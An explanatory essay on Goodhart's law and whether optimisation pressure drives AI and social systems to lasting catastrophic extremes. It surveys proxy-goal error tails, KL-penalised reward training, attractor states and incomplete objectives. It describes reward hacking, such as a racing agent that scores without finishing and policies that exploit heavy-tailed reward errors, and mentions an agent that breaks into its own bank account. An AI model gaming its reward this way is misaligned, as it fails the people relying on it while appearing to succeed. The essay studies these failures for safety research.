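# Whether stronger optimisation drives social and technical systems to catastrophic extremes that persist

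## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Optimisation is the search for states that score high on some target. A company looking for higher profits optimises, and so does the algorithm that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system by adjusting its internal numbers until a score rises. A recurring claim in the study of AI safety is that as systems get better at optimising, harmful extreme outcomes become more likely and, once they occur, sustain themselves. Similar claims appear in engineering and social theory.

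The claim combines three assertions that need separate evidence. The first, *selection*, is that optimisation favours extreme states over moderate ones. The second, *harm*, is that those states are catastrophic by the standards of the people concerned. The third, *persistence*, is that a system which reaches such a state stays there. Any one of them can hold without the others. Athletic training selects for extreme speed, which nobody considers catastrophic. A country can drive on the right for a century because it is in every driver's interest to follow the convention, and this harms no one. A stock market crash hurts many people but may still be over within a year or two.

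Most arguments for the claim establish selection, and the better ones also establish harm, but few establish persistence. This is partly because of the mathematics people use. A theorem about the highest-scoring option describes what a process picks and perhaps how bad the pick is, but it usually leaves out the passage of time and any attempt by people to notice the damage and undo it.

### Proxies, true goals and Goodhart's law

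People can seldom directly optimise what they want from a system, the *true goal*, so the system optimises a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. For example, a school that wants educated pupils counts exam marks. *Reward hacking* is scoring high on the proxy in a way that fails the true goal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) cite an AI agent that learned a racing video game from a badly chosen score and reached a high score without ever completing the course. *Reward-seeking* is a broader, learned disposition to pursue whatever gets graded, across different tasks. The racing agent had learned a trick for one game, whereas a reward-seeking agent would look for the graded quantity in a game it had never played.

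*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once somebody optimises it. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the name to a paper on British monetary management that the economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost on a central-banking blog of a first-person account apparently by Goodhart, gives the background. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the hope of controlling inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. This led Goodhart to remark that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it as a means of control.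 The account describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Strathern's paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), was about the audit of British universities rather than the money supply.

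Neither wording requires the true goal to get worse, since a measure can become useless while the thing it measured stays where it was. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) therefore separates a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage, and only the strong form is evidence of harm.

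The law also covers several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted into four:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest proxy scores also chooses the luckiest errors. The top scorer in an exam is probably able, but probably had a good day too, and will tend to do worse on a resit.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so that its readings there no longer predict damage as they did in milder weather.
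- *Causal*: the intervention itself changes the relationship. A planner who relies on wind-speed data and then builds a great many windmills in one place alters the wind.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure. The stock example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that some people collected by breeding cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, since every inexact measure diverges from its goal at the top end. It is also the mildest of the four mechanisms. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the goal and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with equal spread. A candidate who scores 4 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 2 points above average on the goal. Harder selection still improves the goal, but only by half as much as the proxy score suggests.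 An argument that optimisation leads to catastrophe needs a stronger effect, which people usually look for in the other three mechanisms.

### Optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours states that score high on its target. It differs from *capability*, which is what a system can do. For example, a developer can train a small AI model very hard on one narrow task and barely change a large one. The small model is then under more optimisation pressure, even though the large one can still do more.

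The simplest measure of pressure is the number of candidates a process searches. Scott Garrabrant's 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates this with random numbers. A single number drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from the mean in either direction. The largest of 10,000 draws has a 27% chance of exceeding 4, and the largest of a million is almost certain to. Searching more candidates makes a very rare result likely, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

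Garrabrant's other example concerns small errors in the target. Someone draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. Any draw above 0.998 beats every possible draw at the low end. Ten draws include such a number only about 2% of the time, so the winner may lie near either end, with almost equal chances. Ten thousand draws nearly always include one, so the winner lies near 1. If the target changes slightly, to the number furthest from 0.501, the typical winner out of ten hardly changes, but the winner out of ten thousand moves to the opposite end. A slightly wrong target therefore does little harm under weak optimisation but can ruin the result under strong optimisation. Garrabrant concludes that work on AI needs something like a mathematician's precision even to be approximately right. The arithmetic is sound, but it only describes selection and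 doesn't show that extreme outcomes are harmful or that they persist once selected.

A process can also set a threshold and accept whatever meets it. Manheim and Garrabrant model a regulator that permits every state whose proxy score reaches the threshold, and a higher threshold means more pressure.

Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems by reward, works more gradually. The system tries something, receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable next time. When developers tune a language model on a reward learned from human ratings, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they began with. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues, training then maximises

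E[U(π)] − β·D(π‖π₀)

where U is the reward, π the new behaviour, π₀ the starting behaviour and D the distance between the two. E stands for the average. The smaller the weight β, the further the model can afford to move in pursuit of reward.

The distance D is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible results x. If a model answers yes and no to a question equally often before training, and answers yes 90% of the time afterwards, the divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the model had not changed.

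The same scale applies to cruder methods. If no two candidates tie, keeping the best of n independent draws gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, and picking at random from the top fraction q of candidates gives log(1/q). The best of 100 therefore gives about 3.6, and a random pick from the top 1% gives about 4.6. These values measure only how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour, so a large divergence can be harmless and a small one can be harmful.

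How far a search gets also depends on the distribution it draws from. In a *light-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. Under the bell curve, for example, a value above 8 is about fifty billion times rarer than a value above 4. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extremes are fairly common. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² (for x of 1 or more), a value above 8 is only four times rarer than a value above 4. Searching a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the expected maximum from 3.2 to 4.9 under the bell curve, and from about 56 to about 1,770 under this heavy-tailed distribution. Kwa and colleagues use the standard formal definition, under which a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

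Heavy tails also matter for proxies because when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually only one of them is large. If two strangers' fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it, whereas if their heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. A high proxy score is also a sum, of real merit and error, and the tails of the two determine which is the more likely explanation for the score. Much of the formal work on Goodhart's law depends on this point.

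### Attractor states and restoring forces

The terms used here to describe persistence come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An *attractor state* is a state that a system moves towards from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom and returns there if nudged, so the bottom is the attractor state and the inside of the bowl is its basin. A *restoring force* is anything that pushes a system back towards moderate states. In social and technical systems, candidates include oversight, competition between institutions, and physical limits.

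Philosophers also use the term more loosely and on a much larger scale. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which argues for giving priority to the far future, treats history as a path through the space of all states the world could be in at a single moment. It defines an attractor state as a set of such states that the world tends to remain in for an extremely long time once it has entered. The leading example is human extinction, since the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. A world government might be another. Governments have often changed because of conflict with other states, civil war or revolution, but a world government would have no rival states and might be able to use surveillance technology to prevent insurrection.

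This definition requires a state to persist once reached, but does not require the world to be drawn into it from nearby states. Extinction can therefore count as an attractor state even though a world that had lost most of its people might recover. An attractor state need not be harmful either. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's continued survival as one, to a lesser extent. They are unsure about climate change. It qualifies if a warmer planet is permanently worse to live on, but may not if the main damage comes from a costly but limited period of adaptation, however long the warmth lasts. Theorists of social competition have their own versions of the idea, with their own standards for what counts as lasting.

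An invented equation, which describes no real system, shows what persistence depends on:

dx/dt = (g − k)x − x³

Let x be a system's distance from its moderate middle, positive towards one extreme and negative towards the other. The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes. The number g is the amplifying effect of optimisation, which pushes the system outwards more strongly the further out it is. The number k is the restoring force. The term x³ limits growth, with little effect near the middle but a dominant one further out.

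When k = 1 and g = 0.5, the equation reduces to dx/dt = −0.5x near the middle, so a small disturbance halves about every 1.4 units of time, and the system returns to 0 from any starting point. If g rises to 2 with k unchanged, dx/dt is roughly equal to x near the middle, and small disturbances grow. The middle is still a resting point, like a pencil balanced on its tip, but it no longer attracts the system. A system that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.97 after six units of time and settles at +1, while one that starts at −0.01 settles at −1. The extremes are now attractor states, and the boundary between their basins is at 0.

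Whether extremes persist depends on the size of g relative to k. With g = 2 and k = 3, the system returns to the middle faster than it did with g = 0.5 and k = 1, although the optimisation is four times as strong. Even good evidence of strong optimisation is therefore not enough to establish whether extremes persist. We also need to know how strong the restoring forces are, and whether whatever strengthens the optimisation strengthens them too. For example, better tools for pursuing targets may also improve oversight.

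The extremes in this model last only while the pressure, g, stays above k. If g falls from 2 back to 0.5, a system at +1 returns to the middle. In a different model, dx/dt = (g − k)x + x³ − x⁵ with k still at 1, both the middle and two extremes are attractor states when g lies between 0.75 and 1. A system that strong optimisation has already driven to an extreme then stays there until g falls below 0.75, whereas a system still at the middle recovers from small disturbances until g passes 1. Persistence in this stronger sense, where returning the pressure to its old level does not restore the old state, needs separate evidence. Neither equation represents harm, so +1 could be a state that everybody likes.

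### What formal papers mean by "catastrophic"

In ordinary speech, a catastrophe is ruin, such as mass death or the loss of what people have spent generations building. Formal papers use the word for narrower conditions, which differ from paper to paper.

The mildest sense of "catastrophic" is in Kwa and colleagues' "catastrophic Goodhart", where a trained system obtains arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model the developers started from. This wastes a training run, but it is a disaster only if the starting model was already disastrous or if someone was relying heavily on the improvement.

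At the other end, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call an agent's values catastrophic when unlimited optimisation for them drives human value to the lowest level available. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, diverting one at 0.7 or 0.4 (depending on which), and diverting both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent gives the same values to the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.0. One of the paper's optimisers multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(kv), where v is the agent's value for that outcome and k is optimising power (not the restoring force in the toy equation), then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four outcomes begin equally likely, the crash has a probability of 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and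 over 99% at k = 50.

The formal and everyday senses of "catastrophic" coincide here only because the worst available outcome is a train crash. If it were instead a delay that people value at 0.39, the agent's values would still count as catastrophic in the formal sense. Majka and El-Mhamdi similarly use "strong" Goodhart only for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang had required only harm.

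Two definitions from one group fall between these extremes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold. The upper limit for the threshold is the best that a policy can do with no information about the world or people's preferences. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The lower limit is a little above what a very capable agent would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want, perhaps by rearranging the world into something unrecognisable. The choice of threshold matters because, at the top of this range, anything worse than the robot lying on the floor would count as catastrophic.

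Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), turns the range into a scale. The upper end is the baseline value, what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The lower end is the "orthogonal" value, what they would have if events bore no relation to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but not by a catastrophic amount. An agent that brings things down to the orthogonal value has undone the benefits of past and continuing human effort. Performance is "η-catastrophic" when it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. The paper's worked example is a small grid on which people have been moving towards a place they like. The baseline there is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

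Cross and colleagues also use the term "η-catastrophic" for values, but their η is a ceiling on human value itself, so a larger η is better in their paper but worse in the other.

None of these definitions requires the bad state to last. The grid example comes closest because it adds up value over an unlimited future, but it discounts each step by 10% relative to the one before, so everything after the fiftieth step carries about half of one per cent of the total weight. A collapse that people repair after fifty steps would score almost the same as one they never repair.

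## Selecting on an imperfect measure: when it helps and when it harms

The simplest mathematical model of Goodhart's law treats a proxy score as the true goal plus an error:

M = G + error

Here M is the proxy, G is the true goal, and optimisation means discarding every candidate whose proxy score is m or less. The candidates could be job applicants, research papers or an AI model's draft answers. We ask how good the remaining candidates are on average, which is written E[G | M > m].

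The model leaves out most of what happens in a real search, but we can draw definite conclusions from it about selection and harm. Depending on how the goal and the error vary, raising m can improve the goal indefinitely, stop improving it, or ruin it.

### Why the heavier tail supplies the extremes

Whether a high proxy score probably reflects both merit and error, or only one of them, depends on the tails of their distributions, as discussed in the previous section. Suppose merit and error are independent, each follows a standard bell curve, and the threshold is a proxy score of 10. A candidate at the threshold is then about 70 billion times more likely to have a merit of 5 and an error of 5 than a merit of 0 and an error of 10.

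*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post from the research that led to Kwa and colleagues' paper, contrasts this with a heavy-tailed case in which probabilities shrink like e^(−√|x|). In that case, the lopsided combination is nearly four times as likely as the even one.

When an extreme score probably comes from either high merit or a large error, but not both, the result of selection depends on which has the heavier tail. If merit does, the top scorers are the outstanding candidates. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, almost every candidate who passes a very high threshold does so by luck. When that luck is independent of merit, raising the threshold eventually brings the average merit of those who pass back towards that of the whole population.

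If the error is independent of the goal, selection never leaves the average goal value below that of a random pick, a result the post sets as an exercise. A candidate with more merit needs less luck to pass any given threshold, so passing can only be evidence in favour of merit. Hard selection may lose gains that milder selection had made, but it can do worse than a random pick only if the error depends on the goal.

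### Four outcomes and two meanings of "strong"

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort what can happen into four outcomes, according to what the survivors look like as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal among survivors | Average goal among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
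| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The categories overlap a little, since a goal that falls to its minimum also stays below its maximum.

In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" in its looser sense and judged harm by correlation. In their strong case, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so the very highest scores tend to belong to slightly worse candidates. In one example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution like the 1/x² one above. Selection at first raises the average goal close to 1. Then the correlation turns negative and the average falls, but only to 0.5, the same as for a random pick. This is strong Goodhart by the 2024 definition but weak Goodhart by the 2025 one, so "strong" in the earlier paper does not necessarily mean ruin.

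El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may backfire. Under this rule, even a high correlation of 0.9 allows keeping only as few as a little under half of the candidates. A correlation of 0.99 allows keeping as few as the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

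These numbers depend heavily on how the goal and the error are distributed. In another example from the same paper, where both follow power laws, selection starts to do harm only when someone picks roughly the top one in four million.

### A case where selection keeps helping

Suppose the goal and the error are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and any link between them is a straight line with scatter. Let both average zero, and let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance (positive if large errors tend to accompany high goal values). For high thresholds, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that

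E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If the goal has variance 4, the measurement error has variance 1, and their covariance is zero, candidates who pass a threshold m have an average goal value of about 0.8m. At a threshold of 10, which about one candidate in 260,000 passes, the exact average is 8.4. Each further point on the threshold raises the average by about 0.8, however high the threshold already is.

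Even in this benign case, the proxy becomes a poor guide for ranking the top candidates. Its correlation with the goal is 0.89 across all candidates but only 0.37 among those scoring above 10, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the cutoff rises. A high score is still excellent evidence of merit.

Covariance changes the slope. If c is 1, the expected goal is about 0.71m, because high goal values come with inflated scores. If c is −1.5, the expected goal is 1.25m, so it rises faster than the threshold. This happens because good candidates tend to be underrated, so one that still passes must be very good.

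The slope is negative only if a + c, the covariance between proxy and goal in the whole population, is negative. Selecting on such a proxy makes the goal worse even when selection is weak, and anyone who checked the proxy on ordinary candidates would find this out. Under joint normality, a proxy that helps when selection is weak therefore keeps helping however hard people select.

### A case where it ruins the goal

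In their other case, Majka and El-Mhamdi link the goal and the error in a damaging way. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative. With the error's scale set to 1 and its shape to 3, a candidate with goal value G has an error above x with probability e^(−G(x² − 1)), for any x of at least 1. Large errors are therefore very unlikely unless G is close to zero. Across all candidates, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², so the error has a heavy tail.

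For high thresholds, the expected goal value is then about 1/m². At m = 20, this formula and direct integration of the model both give 0.0025, compared with 1 for a random pick. The formula is less accurate at lower thresholds. At m = 10 it gives 0.01, while integration gives about 0.14 because roughly 1% of the survivors still pass the threshold thanks to a goal value above 9.

At lower thresholds, direct integration shows that the average goal first rises from 1 to about 1.8 near m = 4, then falls back below 1 by m = 7. Someone who tested this proxy under mild selection would have good reason to trust it.

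The general formula for the expected goal, with an error of scale 1 and shape s, is 1/m^(s−1). A larger s means a lighter tail, so a lighter error tail makes the expected goal fall faster. With shape 4 instead of the example's 3, it shrinks like 1/m³ instead of 1/m². This seems to contradict the rule that heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous ones.

This surprising result comes from how the example ties errors to goals. The probability of an error above x and the average goal of the candidates with such an error both equal 1/x^(s−1), so when errors above x are rarer, the candidates who have them are worse on average. The result also depends on measuring pressure by the threshold. If we measure it by the fraction of candidates kept, the difference between the shapes disappears, because keeping the best one in a million leaves an average goal of about one millionth with either shape.

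The example shows that strong Goodhart is possible, but not that it is common, because the relationship between goal and error was deliberately chosen to be unfavourable.

### Light tails do not guarantee safety

The joint bell curve is an unusually favourable case because it allows only a straight-line relationship between goal and error. With other relationships, light-tailed errors can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard bell curve and the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Candidates with goal values between −1 and 1 receive errors with a variance of 4, and everyone else is measured perfectly. Only the candidates in this middle range can score above their true value, so under hard selection they take all the places. Kwa and colleagues say the average goal of those selected tends to 0, but the correct limit is 1, the top of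 the noisy range, because better candidates within that range need less luck to pass the threshold and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. With either limit the average goal stops improving, whereas it would have risen forever if everyone had received errors with the same variance.

A version of this problem arises when a language model answers a question many times and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, picks the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies this for questions that have a right answer. If the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves, with right answers scoring higher on average and wrong answers varying more, accuracy usually improves over the first few samples because of the difference in averages. With very many samples,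 the highest score almost always belongs to a wrong answer because wrong answers vary more, so accuracy falls towards zero, which is worse than picking an answer at random. This can happen without heavy tails, since bell curves don't have them.

The switch comes at roughly

n* = exp(d²/(2s²))

samples, where d is the gap between the average scores and s the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.25, this is about 3,000. If s is 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread of the scores can therefore move the danger point by a factor of ninety.

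El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so by the usual checks the measure is unbiased and equally precise throughout. But the error has a thicker tail for worse candidates. The most extreme errors therefore belong mostly to the worst candidates, and harder selection eventually lowers the selected candidates' average goal value without limit.

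The same paper has a small simulation of how such a link might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates how fast this happens. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scores 56,539 on the true goal, while the setting with the highest proxy score gets only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly say this is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that choosing the highest proxy score can give a very poor result even when proxy and goal are well correlated.

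### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually use the KL penalty described earlier, with its weight β, instead of a threshold. They hope that the reward is fairly accurate for ordinary behaviour, so a model that stays close to such behaviour cannot exploit the reward's errors much.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, loosening the penalty by lowering β raises the true goal, and does so without limit if the goal has no upper limit. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, this raises the average goal by its variance divided by β, so no choice of β lowers it. With a variance of 4, the gain is 4 when β is 1 and 8 when β is 0.5.

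When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can raise the average reward as high as we like while keeping the KL divergence from the starting model as small as we like. Suppose that under the starting model the chance of a reward above x is 1/x², so the average reward is 2. A new model could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would be about 22, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead raised the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the average would again be about 22, but the divergence would be only 0.00015. Rarer and larger rewards would reduce the divergence further. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200.

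If the true goal is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can move its average only slightly. This is how reward can grow without limit while usefulness does not improve, an outcome called "catastrophic Goodhart". The result holds even if the goal and the error depend on each other.

Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post that presents an earlier version of the result, describes them as one family among many high-scoring policies. It says that reward and divergence are more likely to grow together in practice, which leaves room for the goal to improve. A reader objected that the model would have to stumble on some of these enormous rewards during training, and that developers could easily spot them as outliers. The post's author accepted the criticism and revised the post to say that detecting the behaviour would be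 difficult rather than impossible, but still worried about future training methods that people can't inspect so easily.

The weakness is partly specific to KL divergence, where the penalty for an unusual output is the new model's probability of producing it times the logarithm of how much likelier it has become. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Rényi divergence, which raises that likelihood ratio to a power and so penalises large increases far more. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for both jackpots, instead of shrinking to almost nothing. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, for a class of reward distributions that includes many with heavy tails but excludes those with power-law tails. The proof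 does not guarantee that the true goal improves.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the mechanism in training. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards from a small reward model, and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true goal. To create heavy tails, they raised each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 (keeping its sign), which exaggerates extreme scores without changing which of two answers scores higher. With a KL penalty, the larger reward model's score first rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties, it typically rose and levelled off. This is evidence that heavy tails can make a KL penalty fail in a real training run, although the heavy tails here were artificial.

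### The tails of real reward models

To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (based on the Pythia model) and one with 7 billion (Starling). They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but the chat model's text is closer to what training would produce.

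Random samples seldom reach the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The search found text with only a modestly higher reward, which the chat model was astronomically unlikely to write, so it did not turn up the large rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem describes. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. A model that drew only from the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary outputs would have the same divergence and gain far more.

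Later work is consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that reward distributions were often skewed in the middle, but that their upper tails closely followed a bell curve across a range of prompts and models. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for, so the researchers had to add the heavy tails themselves.

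Tail measurements are easy to get wrong, though. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a classifier that gives probabilities between 0 and 1 to score the output of four language models for toxicity. A standard index of tail weight, which is zero for a light tail and positive for a heavy one, came out between 0.9 and 1.2 because scores clustered near the limit of 1. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no limit, the index dropped to about zero or slightly below. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. These were toxicity scores rather than rewards, and both errors made tails look heavier, but small samples could also make a heavy tail look light.

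A more basic problem is that the theory depends on the tail of the *error*, while people have measured the tail of the *reward*. If a reward model gives an ordinary score to advice that would kill the person who follows it, the true value is hugely negative, so the error (reward minus true value) is hugely positive. The reward can therefore have a light tail even when the error has a heavy one. Kwa and colleagues mention that heavy tails in the goal and the error could cancel like this, but think it unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it may well happen in practice. The disagreement is hard to settle without measuring the true goal, which is expensive enough that people use reward models instead.

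Reward models for text may also be a favourable case. The 2024 post lists settings where heavy-tailed error seems much more likely, such as a simulated robot that exploits a bug in its physics engine to score thousands of times above normal, or an agent that is paid in wealth and could break into its own bank account. Financial returns and the losses from some engineering failures are also heavy-tailed.

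### Is strong Goodhart the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw the most pessimistic conclusion from this mathematics. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI system, so any training objective will leave out things that matter. The gap between objective and goal can grow along each neglected dimension. Strong Goodhart would be avoided only if the gap had a lighter tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely in such a complicated setting. They therefore call the strong regime a "plausible default" for continued optimisation. Because the goal cannot be expressed formally, nobody can work out the tail of the gap or predict when optimisation will turn harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

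The premise that objectives are always incomplete is hard to dispute, but the argument from it to the strong regime doesn't hold. Its condition on tails is too strict. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential curve, hard selection raises the goal without limit as long as the goal has no upper bound, even if the goal's tail is lighter still. In the Gaussian case, when the error has a hundred times the variance of the goal, the goal still rises by about a hundredth of a point for each point added to the threshold. Heavy tails alone are not enough for ruin either, because with independent error the average goal falls back only to that of a random pick. Maier and colleagues use "strong" for a negative correlation and a declining goal, which is close to the 2024 definition. Much of the evidence for that regime concerns lost gains rather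 than outcomes worse than doing nothing.

The measured tails are also evidence against the claim by Maier and colleagues, but weaker evidence than they might seem. Each measurement covers the outputs of a single model, whereas Maier and colleagues are considering selection among all the models that training could produce, and nobody has measured the tails of that distribution.

A better argument for their conclusion would start from dependence between the goal and the error, since independence is implausible in most real cases. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that more ambitious plans have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate, so the goal and the error both vary more for them. Dependence can ruin the goal even with light tails, as the right and wrong answers above show. It is also Kwa and colleagues' main explanation for why researchers have seen true performance fall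 under heavy optimisation even though the rewards look light-tailed. But dependence can also help. In the Gaussian case a negative covariance made selection more effective, and a correct formal proof is easy to verify however brilliant it is. Whether harm is the default therefore depends on what the highest-scoring errors look like in a particular domain, which we can't determine from the general theory.

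Maier and colleagues have a stronger case that the onset of harm is unpredictable. In the examples, it ranges from keeping a little under half of the candidates to keeping one in four million, and in some cases it never comes. Yano and colleagues propose a way to estimate it while sampling, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers. This works only for questions with a right answer and a reward model that is sound on average, so it covers much less than general-purpose AI requires. Even without predicting the onset, a developer who checks a sample of outputs against the true goal during training may notice when the results stop improving and go back to an earlier version of the model.

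These models don't show whether the damage would persist or people could reverse it, because they don't describe change over time. A threshold selects from a fixed set of candidates, and a KL penalty compares finished policies. In the dependent example, lowering the threshold from 10 to 4 immediately raises the average goal value from 0.14 to 1.8, since all the discarded candidates are still available. The damage would last only if something removed those candidates or prevented anyone from lowering the threshold.

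## Very capable agents pursuing incomplete objectives

The models in the previous section reduce what people want to a single number and are used to study how often a high proxy score comes from error. In other models, the goal has several parts, the proxy includes only some of them, and an agent acts on the world to raise the proxy. Because the parts compete for the same resources, the agent can raise the proxy by running down the parts the proxy omits, so harm can occur without unlucky errors.

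### Draining whatever the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. Raising any attribute increases utility, the value people place on the whole state, but also uses more of a shared resource, so the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on some of the attributes but not all. The agent changes the world gradually, by any route, until the proxy can't go any higher.

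If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limits on users' attention and on space in the interface. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. One possible path is:

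| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises to its highest possible value and then falls well below where it started. Anyone who checked only the first three stages would conclude that the proxy was a good one.

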